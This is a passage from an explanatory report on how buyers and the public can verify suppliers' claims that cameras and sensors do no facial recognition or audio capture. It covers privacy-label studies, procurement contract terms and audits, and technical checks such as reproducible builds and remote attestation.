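The results range from 8 to over 90 per cent largely because the teams counted different things. Moran and colleagues caution that their label test covered fewer kinds of data than their policy test, so it was less likely to find an omission. In most of these studies, an app with one undeclared item counts the same as an app with twenty.

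Khatun and Bello's figure of over 90 per cent is the least reliable. They compared 14 kinds of data, once for collection and once for sharing, or 28 comparisons per app. In a test set, their language model found about 93 per cent of the collection statements, and about 91 per cent of those it reported were correct. It did slightly worse on sharing. If a typical policy mentions six kinds of data as collected and five as shared, the model would make nearly two mistakes per app. That would produce at least one false mismatch in about 84 per cent of apps, even if every label were accurate. Their finding that about a third of the individual comparisons disagreed is more reliable, because the model's mistakes would cause disagreement in only about 7 per cent of comparisons.

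When checking a claim about a camera, it matters whether the vendor denies collecting data or just doesn't mention it. In the Vision Pro study, 137 apps sent data that their policies didn't mention, but only 12 sent data that their policies said they didn't collect. Labels make developers answer for each kind of data, and 64 apps had labels with false denials. The study doesn't give the total number of denials, so these counts don't show how often a denial is false.

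Kollnig and colleagues found that about 257 of the 374 apps that made the broadest denial, that they collect no data, sent data to a tracking domain before the user had touched anything. Some of those developers may have had a defence, because under Apple's definition an app "collects" data only if somebody can access it for longer than it takes to answer the request. The Waterloo snack machines, which held pictures for milliseconds, might have collected no images by that definition.

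*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) examined 49 apps, some of which had "no data" labels. Every app with such a label had a privacy policy that disclosed collecting or sharing data. A careful reader of the policies could have refuted those labels without recording any network traffic.

### Why the labels are wrong

Many false labels are probably sincere. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) followed over 1.6 million apps for more than a year. Of the apps with labels, 41.8 per cent were labelled as collecting no data. The researchers did not test these claims but thought many developers had probably chosen that answer only because Apple required one.

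Developers also build apps with other companies' code and often don't know what it sends. In the Vision Pro study, only 9 per cent of the omissions from privacy policies involved data that the developer collected directly. The researchers found contact details for 119 developers and received ten replies. Four of the ten had made much the same mistake as Cadillac Fairview, relying on what the code's maker wrote about it.

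In the Spanish study, public-sector apps were the most likely to send data that their privacy policies did not mention. Of 467 such apps, 49.5 per cent did so, compared with 15.1 per cent of 1,720 popular commercial apps. Most of the undeclared data was harmless compared with face matching, typically the phone's model and software version. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a city or university describes its technology more accurately than a company does.

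These rates don't apply directly to cameras. An app label covers many kinds of data, so it can be wrong in many ways, while a denial of facial recognition covers one function. A university is also more likely to know that it bought a face watchlist than an app developer is to know that an advertising library reports the phone's model. The comparison is closer for functions that nobody asked for, such as embeddings that a visitor counter saves by default. Judging by the app figures, a supplier's denial of such functions is probably often wrong.

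### What people read into a privacy policy

Many people trust a privacy policy because it exists. For *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023), Turow, Lelkes and colleagues surveyed 2,014 US adults in August and September 2022, with a margin of error of about three points. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* reports that 56 per cent did not understand the term "privacy policy", often thinking it means that a company won't share their data without permission.

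Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of internet users thought a privacy policy ensured confidentiality, while 44 per cent knew that it did not. In 2003, 57 per cent of home internet users gave a similar wrong answer. *Persistent Misperceptions* (2018) analyses national surveys from 2009, 2012 and 2015 that asked much the same question. The wording changed between surveys, so the figures can't show a precise trend, but people's understanding does not seem to have improved much over two decades of internet use. A page headed "Camera privacy" may therefore reassure many visitors who never read it.

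The American Marketing Association's *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (2023) summarises research by Brough, Norton, Sciarappa and John, who found that privacy notices reduced trust and made people less willing to buy. They compared the notices to bulletproof glass in a house, which makes a visitor wonder whether the neighbourhood is safe. Most managers they asked had expected notices to make customers feel more secure. The notices lowered trust even when they emphasised protection, but not when people already had a reason to be distrustful.

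Wang and Dubey (2024), in *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, found that specific promises can raise trust in an organisation that people trust little at first. They asked 494 Americans to imagine donating medical records to a company or a non-profit. Some read a specific guarantee, for example that the organisation would delete the data after a set time or use it only for the stated purpose. Without a guarantee, about half expected a company to protect their privacy in such ways. A specific guarantee raised that share to roughly the level for non-profits. It made little difference for non-profits, to which 89 per cent were willing to donate without any promise.

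Together, these results suggest that a specific promise helps an organisation people already doubt, but does nothing for one they trust, or even harms it somewhat. If so, a denial of facial recognition would reassure people more if it came from a shop, or from a university in a dispute over surveillance, than from a university nobody suspected. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments included no questions about cameras.

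Some of Wang and Dubey's participants also read that experts, or the donors themselves, could audit the guarantee. This made them more willing to donate only when a company promised to use the data solely for its stated purpose. If customers generally react this way, a supplier gains almost as much from an unaudited promise as from an audited one, and has little commercial reason to pay for the audit. A visible seal may persuade customers better than a sentence about auditing. Edelman cites research in which online merchants with seals charged more without losing customers.

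None of these studies tested whether people believe true claims more than false ones. There is little reason to expect that they do, because a false denial can use the same words as a true one. People are also often wrong about their own devices. In a laboratory study cited by Khatun and colleagues, about 30 per cent of users wrongly thought that their smart home devices collected no personal information, and 58 per cent thought that a device kept their data forever when it deleted the data after a time.

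Khatun and colleagues gave 35 owners reports of the traffic from their own devices and showed simulated reports to another 132 people online. In both groups, people whose expectations the report confirmed were more satisfied and more inclined to keep using the device. This gives some support for publishing test results along with a denial, though the participants were comparing the reports with their own expectations, not with a company's statement.

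### The case for self-certification

Defenders of self-certification can argue that it is cheap, puts a promise on record and makes the supplier liable if the promise is false. The evidence is strongest on cost. Apple's labels cover more than a million apps, while BBBOnLine, which made careful checks, issued 631 certificates before it stopped accepting applicants.

A self-declaration can also be evidence, even when it is often false. In the study by Kollnig and colleagues, 31 per cent of the apps labelled as collecting no data contacted no tracking domain at first start, compared with about 9 per cent of the apps that disclosed some collection. If those two groups made up the whole sample, the average was about 14 per cent, so the label roughly doubled the chance that an app contacted no tracking domain. The label was still false more often than true, but it was better evidence than TRUSTe's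 paid seal, which was a sign that a site was less trustworthy.

The record is useful because researchers can test it. All the studies of app labels were possible only because every developer had answered the same questions. But a false answer can stay on record for a long time. In the longitudinal study, nearly all developers left their labels unchanged, and those who did change them usually declared more data collection. Apple reproduced the Vision Pro study's findings, but only two of the 119 developers the researchers contacted are known to have agreed to improve their disclosures.

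Liability is the weakest part of the case, at least as regulators have enforced it. TRUSTe gave up $200,000, which was less than $200 for each recheck it skipped, while a site could pay up to $7,999 a year for certification. The prospect of losing the $200,000 seven years later would not have worried a company that wanted to save money on checking.

A precise declaration is more useful than a vague one because it is easier to refute. A supplier can write "This software computes no face embeddings" as easily as "no facial recognition".

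## Contract terms that make a claim enforceable

A customer can do little about a brochure's claim that software computes no face embeddings except try to refute it, but if the supplier makes the same claim in the contract, the customer can demand proof and seek compensation if the claim is false. How much this helps depends on the contract's wording and whether the customer asks for proof. The University of Waterloo had a reasonably good contract for its snack machines but still did not know that they contained face software.

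### What Waterloo asked for and what it got

Waterloo's request for proposals, issued in June 2023, was fairly thorough, judging by the account of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. Bidders had to describe the technology in their machines, state each model's data and network requirements, explain any subcontractor's role, and diagram how personal data would flow. The agreement with Adaria, the winning bidder, required the company and its subcontractors to follow Ontario's privacy law. When the agreement ended, they had to destroy all digital copies of the data and confirm this in writing. The university could also hire an outside firm to audit information security.

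John Gayle, the regulator's investigator, found these terms reasonable and blamed the purchasing process instead. Waterloo has a questionnaire for projects that will substantially change how it handles personal information. Its questions cover technology that could raise privacy risks, such as biometrics and surveillance capabilities. Nobody filled it in for the snack machines because staff believed the machines would collect only payment details.

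Adaria's proposal did not mention face software and stated that Adaria would use no subcontractors, but it contained some hints. It promised new "Intelligent" machines from MARS, described testing product innovations with that company, and enclosed a brochure saying that the machines needed "High Traffic/Dwell Time", meaning places where many people pass or linger. Gayle thought this should have prompted a closer look. But machines also sell more snacks in busy places, so the hints are easier to see now than they were in 2023.

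Gayle concluded that a privacy impact assessment would probably have exposed the problem, but that would have depended on who answered the questions. Staff who thought the machines took only card payments could have answered "no" to the question about biometrics. Gayle also thought that Adaria should have done an assessment, but Adaria seems not to have known about the face software either. Somebody would have had to ask MARS or Invenda, or read the manufacturer's brochures as the students later did.

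The university's audit right covered information security. An auditor could have completed the audit by checking how well Adaria protected card data, without opening a machine. The agreement's duties on subcontractors arguably did not cover Invenda, the machines' maker, because Adaria had no contract with it.

The university argued that it had never contracted for face detection, so Adaria was not acting as its service provider when the machines captured faces. Gayle still held the university responsible. Better drafting would not have made the collection lawful either. Under Ontario's law, a public body may collect personal information only if a statute expressly authorises it, if the information is for law enforcement, or if it is necessary to a lawful activity. Facial images may help a snack company understand its customers, but they are not necessary for selling snacks.

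Waterloo accepted Gayle's recommendations and agreed to review its privacy policies, check suppliers and their technology at every stage of a purchase, and, where appropriate, carry out a privacy impact assessment of new "smart" technology or have the supplier do so.

### A weak clause and a strong one

Many buyers would be content with a clause such as "The vendor shall not use facial recognition." A stronger version, written here as an illustration, has several parts:

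1. No part of the system, including servers and cloud services, contains software that computes face embeddings, compares faces, estimates traits from faces, classifies sounds or transcribes speech. No device contains a microphone.
2. If the supplier cannot remove one of these functions, it lists the function in a schedule and does not license it to the customer.
3. The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any update that adds or changes a listed function, and installs it only with the customer's written consent.
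4. Every month the supplier delivers an export of all settings, and a log of every change to them and every search.
5. The customer, or an examiner it chooses, may inspect any device, copy its firmware and examine stored records.
6. The supplier obtains the same commitments from every company that makes, hosts or maintains any part of the system.
7. The supplier uses the data only to provide the service, and lets an examiner confirm that it has deleted them.
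8. If the supplier breaks any of these terms, it corrects the fault within 14 days, pays for the inspection and refunds its fees for the period. The customer may end the contract and publish the findings.

| What happens | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier matches visitors against a watchlist | Breach | Breach |
| The customer's own guards turn on a face watchlist | No breach, since the vendor did nothing | Breach by the supplier, if it left the function in or licensed it |
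| The software stores embeddings that nobody compares | Arguable | Breach |
| The cameras estimate age and gender | Probably no breach | Breach |
| A hosting company compares faces to detect fraud | Arguable, since the vendor did not do it | Breach |
| An update adds face matching, turned off by default | No breach | Breach, unless the customer consented |
| A sensor turns speech into text | No breach | Breach |
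| The supplier trains face software on the footage | Arguable | Breach |
| Police run a copy of the footage through their own software | No breach | No breach |

The weak clause covers the most blatant case, and a supplier will sign it without legal review. Neither version covers the police search, so the institution also needs its own rules on who may receive footage, though these can't override a warrant.

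Naming each banned function in the contract matters because suppliers choose what to call their features. ID.me told its clients about "Duplicate Face Detection", and a client whose contract banned only "facial recognition" would have had to argue about whether the ban covered it. *Privacy and Access in Public Sector Contracting with Third Party Service Providers* (2024), a guide from the Ontario regulator (IPC), similarly advises institutions to write out specific privacy rules, because a supplier based elsewhere may not know what a general duty to obey Ontario law involves. The guide also treats information that a supplier creates by analysis as collected information, which would presumably include an age estimated from a face.

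Leaving a function out of the software is better than switching it off, but many buyers won't be able to get this because makers often ship the same software to every customer, and few will produce a special version for a school. An unlicensed function is next best, since the customer's staff cannot turn it on without going back to the supplier, which leaves an invoice or an email. The supplier could still enable it remotely, so the customer also needs the monthly export.

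The term on updates can delay security fixes. A customer who insisted on 30 days' notice of the fix for the Halo's security flaws would have left its sensors open to eavesdropping for weeks after the researchers' talk. A sensible exception allows security fixes immediately, provided that the supplier lists everything else the update changes and sends a fresh export afterwards. The list matters because suppliers may bundle new features with security fixes, as happened with the Halo update.

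Suppliers may also use recordings in ways the customer never agreed to. McMaster University in Ontario used exam software that recorded video and audio of students taking tests at home. Ontario IPC's *AI on campus* reports that the software company used the recordings to improve its product without students' consent, partly through outside researchers. Ontario's privacy commissioner found McMaster's contractual safeguards insufficient. A camera supplier could likewise train face-matching software on a customer's footage without matching any faces for that customer.

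Deletion terms usually ask for written confirmation, as Waterloo's did. The person who signs it may sincerely but wrongly believe the data are gone, as somebody at Mappedin might have believed about its decommissioned server, so it's better for the contract to let an examiner check. In a case about a school board, the regulator recommended that suppliers confirm deletion on request and that their duties survive any change of name, structure or ownership (Ontario IPC's *Privacy Complaint Report*). Small security companies change hands often enough for the second term to matter.

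### Model terms a buyer can copy

In the European Union, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applies when a supplier processes personal data for a buyer. Their contract must oblige the supplier to allow audits and inspections, to delete or return the data at the end, and to pass the same duties on to any further processor. However, a supplier that claims to process no personal data will also claim that Article 28 does not apply, and the article does not normally cover a company that only sells equipment for the customer to run. In either case, the buyer still needs an audit clause.

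The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) contain an audit clause. The document is a working draft with no official standing, which public bodies may adapt. The clause allows one audit per calendar year, and another after any "substantial modification". The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interview and open its premises. If the audit finds defects and the supplier misses the deadline for fixing them, it is automatically in default. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions. The buyer pays its own auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes no fee if the supplier has failed in its obligations.

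Some other terms would also help a checker. The supplier must hand over documents that would let a third party judge whether the system complies, including firmware versions and, where the AI is part of a product, pictures of its internal layout. Such a picture might have shown the microphones in a Halo. The supplier must also keep the system's automatic logs and deliver them when the contract ends.

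The model has a place for the buyer to describe what the system is and what it is for, but not to list what it must not contain. An update counts as a substantial modification only if it affects compliance with the clauses or changes the intended purpose, so a supplier could argue that an update adding a dormant face-matching function does neither. The audit article mentions the supplier's staff and premises but not those of its subcontractors.

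The EU's AI Act treats remote biometric identification as high-risk, so a camera with face matching would call for the full version of the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. A camera sold as having no such function would usually fall under the light version, which covers everything else. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells points out that the light version has no default terms on compliance and audit. The buyers who most need to check a seller's denial would therefore lack the contract terms to do so, unless their purchasing office uses the full version.

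In the United States, the best-known contract templates come from the GovAI Coalition. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the city founded the group in 2023 after suppliers hesitated to answer its questions about privacy and data. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports that the group had more than 3,000 members in 900 government agencies by 2026. The coalition says its standard clauses cover subjects including auditing and ongoing monitoring. It designed them to supplement an agency's existing privacy and cybersecurity terms.

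The coalition also has a FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that suppliers answer about their systems. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scored 39 completed forms. Most suppliers adequately explained what their product was for, and 16 earned the top score for this. But 21 reported no performance results, and 22 gave almost no useful information about their training data. One wrote that it had collected the data "with proprietary methods". The coalition's own review mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether it is accurate.

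Kim and Kesari want states to require such a form before awarding or renewing any AI contract. That would make the form harder to ignore, though not necessarily more informative. Kuehnert and colleagues found that suppliers already limit what they disclose because they fear legal trouble and competitors, and binding answers might well be even vaguer. A specific question such as "Does any part of the system compute face embeddings, whether or not the function is on?" leaves much less room for vagueness than an open one such as "describe your system."

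Federal purchasers may get broader terms. The General Services Administration's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, a draft contract clause, would forbid suppliers to train AI on government data or keep the data longer than the contract allows. According to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, contractors would also have to disclose all the AI systems they use in the work. They would have to secure the government's rights from service providers at any tier as well. Waterloo's agreement arguably didn't cover Invenda, but a term like that would have. However, a contractor in Adaria's position can't disclose software it doesn't know about.

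An audit right can also be too narrow to help. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025) let the state audit the quality of generative AI training data at any time, given reasonable notice. That would help someone investigate a biased chatbot, but not find a face watchlist.

### Ontario's duty to assess before collecting

Ontario law now requires what Gayle recommended to Waterloo. Since 1 July 2025, provincial bodies, including universities, colleges and hospitals, have had to complete a privacy impact assessment before collecting any personal information and update it when the purpose changes substantially. The same duty will apply to municipalities, school boards and police services boards from 1 January 2027, according to Open Council's *Privacy Impact Assessments (PIA) required for provincial institutions* (2026). The University of Toronto told its staff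 in *Mandatory privacy impact assessments coming July 1, 2025* (2025) that the duty covers changes to existing systems as well as new ones, so upgrading a building's cameras could trigger it.

The commissioner can also issue binding orders under the 2025 changes, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. When the McMaster investigation ended in 2024, the office could only make recommendations, and it complained publicly about this.

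The duty might still have missed Waterloo's machines. It applies when an institution is about to collect personal information, and Waterloo's staff thought the machines would collect only payment details. An honest assessment based on that belief would have covered only card payments. The regulator's guidance partly addresses this by advising institutions to record their reasons when they decide against an assessment. Gayle received no such record from Waterloo. A buyer could reduce this risk further by first requiring each bidder to ask the manufacturer, and then state in writing, whether the product contains a camera, a microphone or any software that processes faces or speech. Staff would then use the answers to decide whether personal information is involved.

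### How often buyers use their rights

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often public buyers audit their technology suppliers. The available evidence suggests that many contracts don't give buyers the right to audit, and that buyers who have that right often don't use it.

Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Only 5.3 per cent, or about 200, concerned transparency, a category that includes audit rights and reporting duties. That averages less than one per contract, and some contracts must have several, so many probably have none.

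The evidence about neglect comes from a data breach at PowerSchool, whose software stores school records. In December 2024 the company discovered that an intruder had used a subcontractor's login to copy the records of millions of Canadians. The case did not involve cameras, but two regulators used it to examine how dozens of customers had supervised the same supplier.

In Alberta, 33 school bodies reported the PowerSchool breach. Most told the regulator they had relied on the security terms in PowerSchool's agreements. According to the Alberta OIPC's *Investigation Report Regarding PowerSchool Breach* (2025), those terms looked adequate on paper and the bodies could reasonably rely on them, but PowerSchool's actual security had flaws. Most of the bodies lacked adequate policies for evaluating and periodically auditing a supplier. The agreements' "Audits and Compliance Reports" section offered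 customers information about PowerSchool's ISO certificate and SOC 2 reports, but did not provide for a school to send its own examiner.

Ontario's investigation of the PowerSchool breach covered 20 school boards and the Ministry of Education. Chaudhary's *IPC Rules*, a law firm's summary, reports that some of their contracts were outdated and lacked key terms, such as audit rights. Where the terms were adequate, the institutions failed to enforce them and did not make sure PowerSchool delivered the audit reports the contracts required. After the breach, PowerSchool refused to share its full forensic reports despite a contractual duty to do so. The regulator recommended penalties for non-compliance in future agreements, which seems right, because a contractual duty has little force if the supplier can refuse it without consequence.

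Regulators noticed these PowerSchool customers because something had gone wrong, and schools that supervise their suppliers better may be missing from the sample. But these customers had not chosen PowerSchool out of carelessness, and the intruder targeted the supplier, not the worst-run schools, so the sample may be fairly typical.

Rare audits can still deter a supplier if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a customer has a 5 per cent chance of auditing each year, and the contract runs for seven years, the average length in EPIC's collection of state AI contracts. The chance of at least one audit is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. If removing a face-matching function would cost the supplier $10,000, and an audit would certainly find it, the penalty has to exceed about $33,000 for removal to be the cheaper choice. A clause that only obliges the supplier to fix the fault would not deter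 it, since it could wait for an audit and pay the $10,000 then.

A routine delivery, such as the monthly settings export, is easier to enforce than an audit because anybody can see when it hasn't arrived. But Ontario's school boards did not chase the reports they were owed, so even a routine delivery needs a mechanism that doesn't depend on staff motivation. The simplest is to make the export a condition of payment, so that the accounts department holds the invoice until the file arrives, regardless of who runs the security office.

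### Small buyers

A town of 8,000 people can't dictate contract terms to a multinational camera company, and it may not have the staff to check the company's claims. *Advocacy Update*, published by AMCTO, the association of Ontario's municipal clerks, reports that more than 80 per cent of the province's municipalities have fewer than 50,000 people. In many of them, one employee handles privacy and records requests along with some 80 other statutory duties. Someone with that workload is unlikely to compare firmware hashes to verify a vendor's claim.

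Mondaq's *The PowerSchool IPC report* notes that buyers may also have few suppliers to choose from, and that managing one properly takes staff time. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, advice for public buyers, warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

Regulators and reformers favour joint purchasing. Ontario's commissioner urged school boards to negotiate jointly with education technology companies, partly to gain leverage over what documents suppliers provide. American states already share contracts on a large scale. Kim and Kesari report that one cooperative programme, NASPO ValuePoint, negotiated more than four in five of the state AI contracts in EPIC's collection. One state negotiates the contract and the others adopt it, including any omissions, so a missing audit clause can affect dozens of governments.

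In some ways, a government's bargaining power depends more on timing than on size. Kim and Kesari argue that a government loses most of its leverage once it signs, because reopening the main terms is slow and expensive. A small town choosing among three bids has more power over the eventual supplier than it will have during the seven-year contract that follows.

An honest supplier should be able to accept parts of the strong clause easily. If its product contains no microphone, it gives up nothing by saying so in the contract, so a refusal is informative. A cautious lawyer may strike out an inspection right for reasons unrelated to faces or sound, but if a supplier advertises "no audio recording" and won't put "no microphone" in the contract, the buyer has reason to check the product for a microphone. Even a buyer with no bargaining power can ask whether the supplier would sign such a statement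 and keep the reply.

### People who never signed

The students, shoppers or residents a camera films are not parties to the contract, so they generally cannot sue a supplier for breaking a promise it made to the buyer. English law lets a contract give outsiders the right to enforce a term, and American courts may let outsiders sue if the parties clearly meant the contract to benefit them. But few suppliers would agree to a term that lets several thousand people sue them.

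Under the European model clauses, a public body may publish the conclusions of an audit, and it may share the technical documentation with third parties if it uses an optional term on AI registers. If a university published its strong clause and the monthly exports, without network addresses, its students could check the denial posted on its website. Publication would also make it harder for the university to change its position quietly.

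A contract restrains a supplier only if the customer wants to hold the supplier to it. The customer may want face matching too, and no clause can stop the two from agreeing to amend the contract to allow it. If the contract requires them to publish any amendment at least 30 days before it takes effect, the people on camera can at least find out in time to object.

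## Designs that let outsiders check a device

A contract term works only if the customer wants to enforce it, but some designs let the people on camera check a claim themselves. The simplest designs leave out hardware the claim rules out, such as a microphone. The most elaborate let a device prove which software it is running, so that anyone can look up what that software does.

### Leaving the part out

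A claim that a sensor has no microphone is the easiest to check, but leaving out the microphone rules out some functions, such as reacting to a spoken "Help Emergency." A school that only wants to detect smoke and vaping doesn't need those functions. Other parts can respond faintly to sound, and researchers have recovered traces of speech from the motion sensors in phones, but these parts are very poor substitutes for a microphone.

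A sensor can also be too coarse to show a face. For example, a heat sensor that counts people might divide its view into 32 by 24 points and have a 110-degree lens. At two metres, its picture would cover a width of about 5.7 metres, so a face 16 centimetres wide would span less than one point. To span 20 points, the minimum cited in the Waterloo case, the face would have to be about 9 centimetres from the lens.

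Some products use software to blur the output of a sharp camera. A new setting or update could bring the detail back, so the checker should look up the sensor's own resolution. Even if the sensor is coarse, software can combine many pictures of a moving person into a sharper one, within limits. A coarse sensor can also reveal height, build and way of walking, which may be enough to recognise somebody in an office that only four people use.

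### Shutters, switches and lights

People can see whether a shutter covers a camera's lens, and software cannot open a shutter that moves only by hand. In a comment on Schneier's *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights* (2026), a reader described a laptop with a sliding shutter that shows red when it covers the camera. A shutter would suit a meeting room camera much better than a corridor camera meant to film all day, and it does not stop a microphone from recording.

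A microphone switch works as well as a shutter if it cuts the microphone's power. One laptop owner found, after changing the operating system, that Wi-Fi could be turned on whatever the position of the laptop's "hardware" Wi-Fi switch. The switch had presumably only sent a signal that the old software acted on. A technician can check for this problem by measuring whether the microphone still has power when its switch is off.

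An indicator light is most trustworthy when it shares a power supply with the sensor, because the sensor then can't run while the light is off. In some older MacBooks, the light instead depended on a control signal, and researchers who reprogrammed the camera's controller could film with the light off. The 2024 conference talk *Lights Out* demonstrated a similar attack on the webcams in a few classic ThinkPad laptops.

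Apple's MacBook Neo shows a green dot on the screen instead of using a separate camera light. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) quotes Apple's claim that even malicious software with the highest privileges cannot use the camera without the dot appearing. The developer Guilherme Rambo, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that the code for the dot runs in a part of the chip separate from the main operating system, and called it "almost as secure" as a hardware light. The dot is harder for an outsider to check than a hardware light, because a technician can trace the light's wiring but has to trust Apple's description of the chip.

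An indicator light on a security camera would normally be on all day and would look the same whether or not the software matched faces. It would be more useful on a device whose owner says the microphone is off.

### From source code to a running device

Checking for face matching usually means checking software. An outsider needs to know what the software does and whether the device is running it. Four kinds of evidence together can establish both.

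Programmers write source code, and a step called a build converts it into the file that a device runs. If the source code is published, anyone who can read code can search it for functions that process faces or speech. Secluso, a home security camera that runs on a Raspberry Pi, has public source code. One of its developers, posting as arrdalan in *Show HN*, wrote that the camera's software detects people, pets and vehicles on the device, and a reader of the code can check whether it does anything else. But published source code does not prove that the software on a particular camera was built from it.

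A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always produce the same file, byte for byte. This lets an outsider check that the maker's file came from the stated source. The checker builds the software independently and compares the fingerprint (hash) of the result with that of the maker's file. Secluso supplies scripts that build the software and compare the hashes. Its developers describe everything except the iPhone app as reproducible.

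Even a small difference, such as the time of the build or the name of the folder, prevents a match. In July 2026, F-Droid's *Reproducibility status for Secluso* (2026) recorded three attempts to rebuild Secluso's Android app, and none matched the published file. These failures are not a sign of dishonesty, and they concern the phone app rather than the camera, but they show that claims of reproducibility also need testing.

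A public log of software releases guards against a maker that shows reviewers a clean version and sends a customer a different one. The maker enters the fingerprint of every release in the log. In the simplest kind of log, each entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an old entry would change every later one, and anyone who had kept a copy of the log would notice. The log does not show whether a release is harmless, so somebody still has to examine each one.

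Remote attestation shows outsiders which software version a device is running. A chip in the device signs a fingerprint of the software with a private key that should never leave the chip, and an outsider can compare the fingerprint with that of a known version. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) distinguishes remote attestation from secure boot, which stops a device from starting unapproved software but gives outsiders no evidence of what is running.

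### A worked example

Suppose a university denies using cameras with facial recognition, and the camera maker provides all four kinds of evidence. A student group asks an engineer to check one camera.

1. The engineer downloads the source code for version 4.2 and finds a motion detector and a model that recognises people and vehicles, but no library or model for detecting, analysing or matching faces.
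2. The engineer builds the software and computes the fingerprint of the result, a string of 64 characters that begins 7d3e.
3. The maker's public log lists the same 64 characters for version 4.2.
4. The engineer sends the camera a random number. The chip signs a message containing that number and the fingerprint recorded when the camera loaded its software.
5. The engineer uses the chip maker's certificate to check the signature, then confirms that the random number is the one sent and that the fingerprint matches all 64 characters.

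The random number prevents the camera from replaying an answer it gave before somebody changed the software.

The result is strong evidence that the camera started with version 4.2, which has no face library. To show that the camera can't match faces, the fingerprint also has to cover the models as well as the programs, and the software has to refuse to load anything else. Otherwise, if the camera has a general engine that can run many kinds of model, somebody could add one that matches faces later. Secluso's camera uses such an engine, ONNX Runtime, though its developers were working to replace it. Attestation at start-up also misses an attack that changes the software in memory afterwards.

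The engineer also needs to know that the answer came from the camera on the wall. A dishonest operator could pass the request to an unmodified camera in a cupboard. Unplugging the wall camera to see whether the answers stop would catch a crude version of this trick.

Finally, the chip has to keep its key secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted signing keys from current server chips with equipment costing under $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign any fingerprint. Camera chips have different designs, so attacking them may cost more or less. Imamura recommends that a neutral party host machines that issue this kind of evidence, but the institution whose claim is in doubt normally has possession of the camera.

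### Footage that leaves the camera

The worked example does not cover what happens to the footage. If the camera sends its video to a recorder, and an operator exports a clip to a face-matching program on another computer, the camera's software does not change, so its fingerprint remains 7d3e….

Attestation can cover some of these later steps if every computer that receives the data also attests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that need more computing power than the user's Apple device has, works this way. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised that users' devices would send data only to servers that prove they are running publicly listed software. Apple also promised to publish every version of that software in a log that it can add to but not alter.

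In October 2024 Apple opened Private Cloud Compute to outside checks. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anybody with a suitable Mac can list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the programs and run them in a simulated server. Apple offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and $100,000 for a way to run software that the servers had not attested to. It published source code for only some components, so outsiders have to analyse the compiled programs for the rest, as in firmware analysis.

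Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access for the company's own staff, even during a serious outage. A camera system designed this way would have no administrator's menu for turning on face matching, and an outsider could confirm that by inspecting the software.

Google uses a comparable system to analyse how people use AI features. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes how devices encrypt their data and list the processing steps they allow. A key service with public source code gives only those steps access to the data. A camera could in principle encrypt its video so that only recorders without face recognition software could open it. But guards would still have to watch the video, and anyone can photograph a screen. A police force with a warrant would also need a copy that it could open.

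### How often the chain is complete

Attestation is much less useful without a reproducible build. Imamura points out that if the maker keeps the software secret, an outsider learns only that "something with this digest is running". A digest is a fingerprint of the software, so the outsider still has to take the maker's word for what the software does.

Many existing systems do not give outsiders enough to check them. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 projects that run in protected areas of server chips and can attest to their software. They could reproduce the fingerprints of only ten, seven from public documents and three with the developers' help. Of the rest, 88 did not supply both the source code and something to compare it with, either a fingerprint or a finished program. About a quarter of the sample were academic prototypes, none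 of them reproducible, but the rate among the other 84 projects was still only 12 per cent.

The causes were often mundane. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework produced the wrong fingerprint until its developers disclosed the name of the folder they built it in. Versions of two popular programs, MongoDB and NGINX, created a new security certificate during each build, so no two builds could match. Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, ten of whom did not treat reproducibility as a priority or did not consider it at all. Large companies are still working on the problem too. *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026), a proposal for an October 2026 conference, describes a proof of concept at Meta for making the core of the operating system on WhatsApp's protected servers reproducible.

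With an attestable build, a checker doesn't have to rebuild the software and get an identical file. The software is built inside a protected area of a chip, which signs a statement that particular source code produced a particular file. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 42 seconds to start and made the build take 14 per cent longer, with no changes to the source code. The drawback, as *Kettle* (2026) notes, is that the checker has to trust the chip.

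### What camera buyers can get

No camera maker appears to offer buyers all four kinds of evidence. Axis, a large maker of security cameras, offers some of the necessary hardware. Its white paper on Edge Vault security features (Axis, 2026) describes a certificate that proves a device came from its factory, secure boot, and signed video, which shows whether anybody has altered a recording. These features let a buyer confirm that a camera is running Axis's software, but not check what that software does. The white paper also mentions an "attestation report", but this covers only the key that signs the video.

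Axis's signed video could still help a checker, because the signed data include the operating system version. A recording from March could show which version the camera was running then, and the checker could compare it with the release notes. The recording would not show whether face matching was on. Axis states that secure boot protects the operating system but not the configuration, and the cameras can also run add-on applications. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a similar design, in which a protected part of the chip signs each picture. This design is also meant to prove where a picture came from, and a face-matching program could run on the same pictures.

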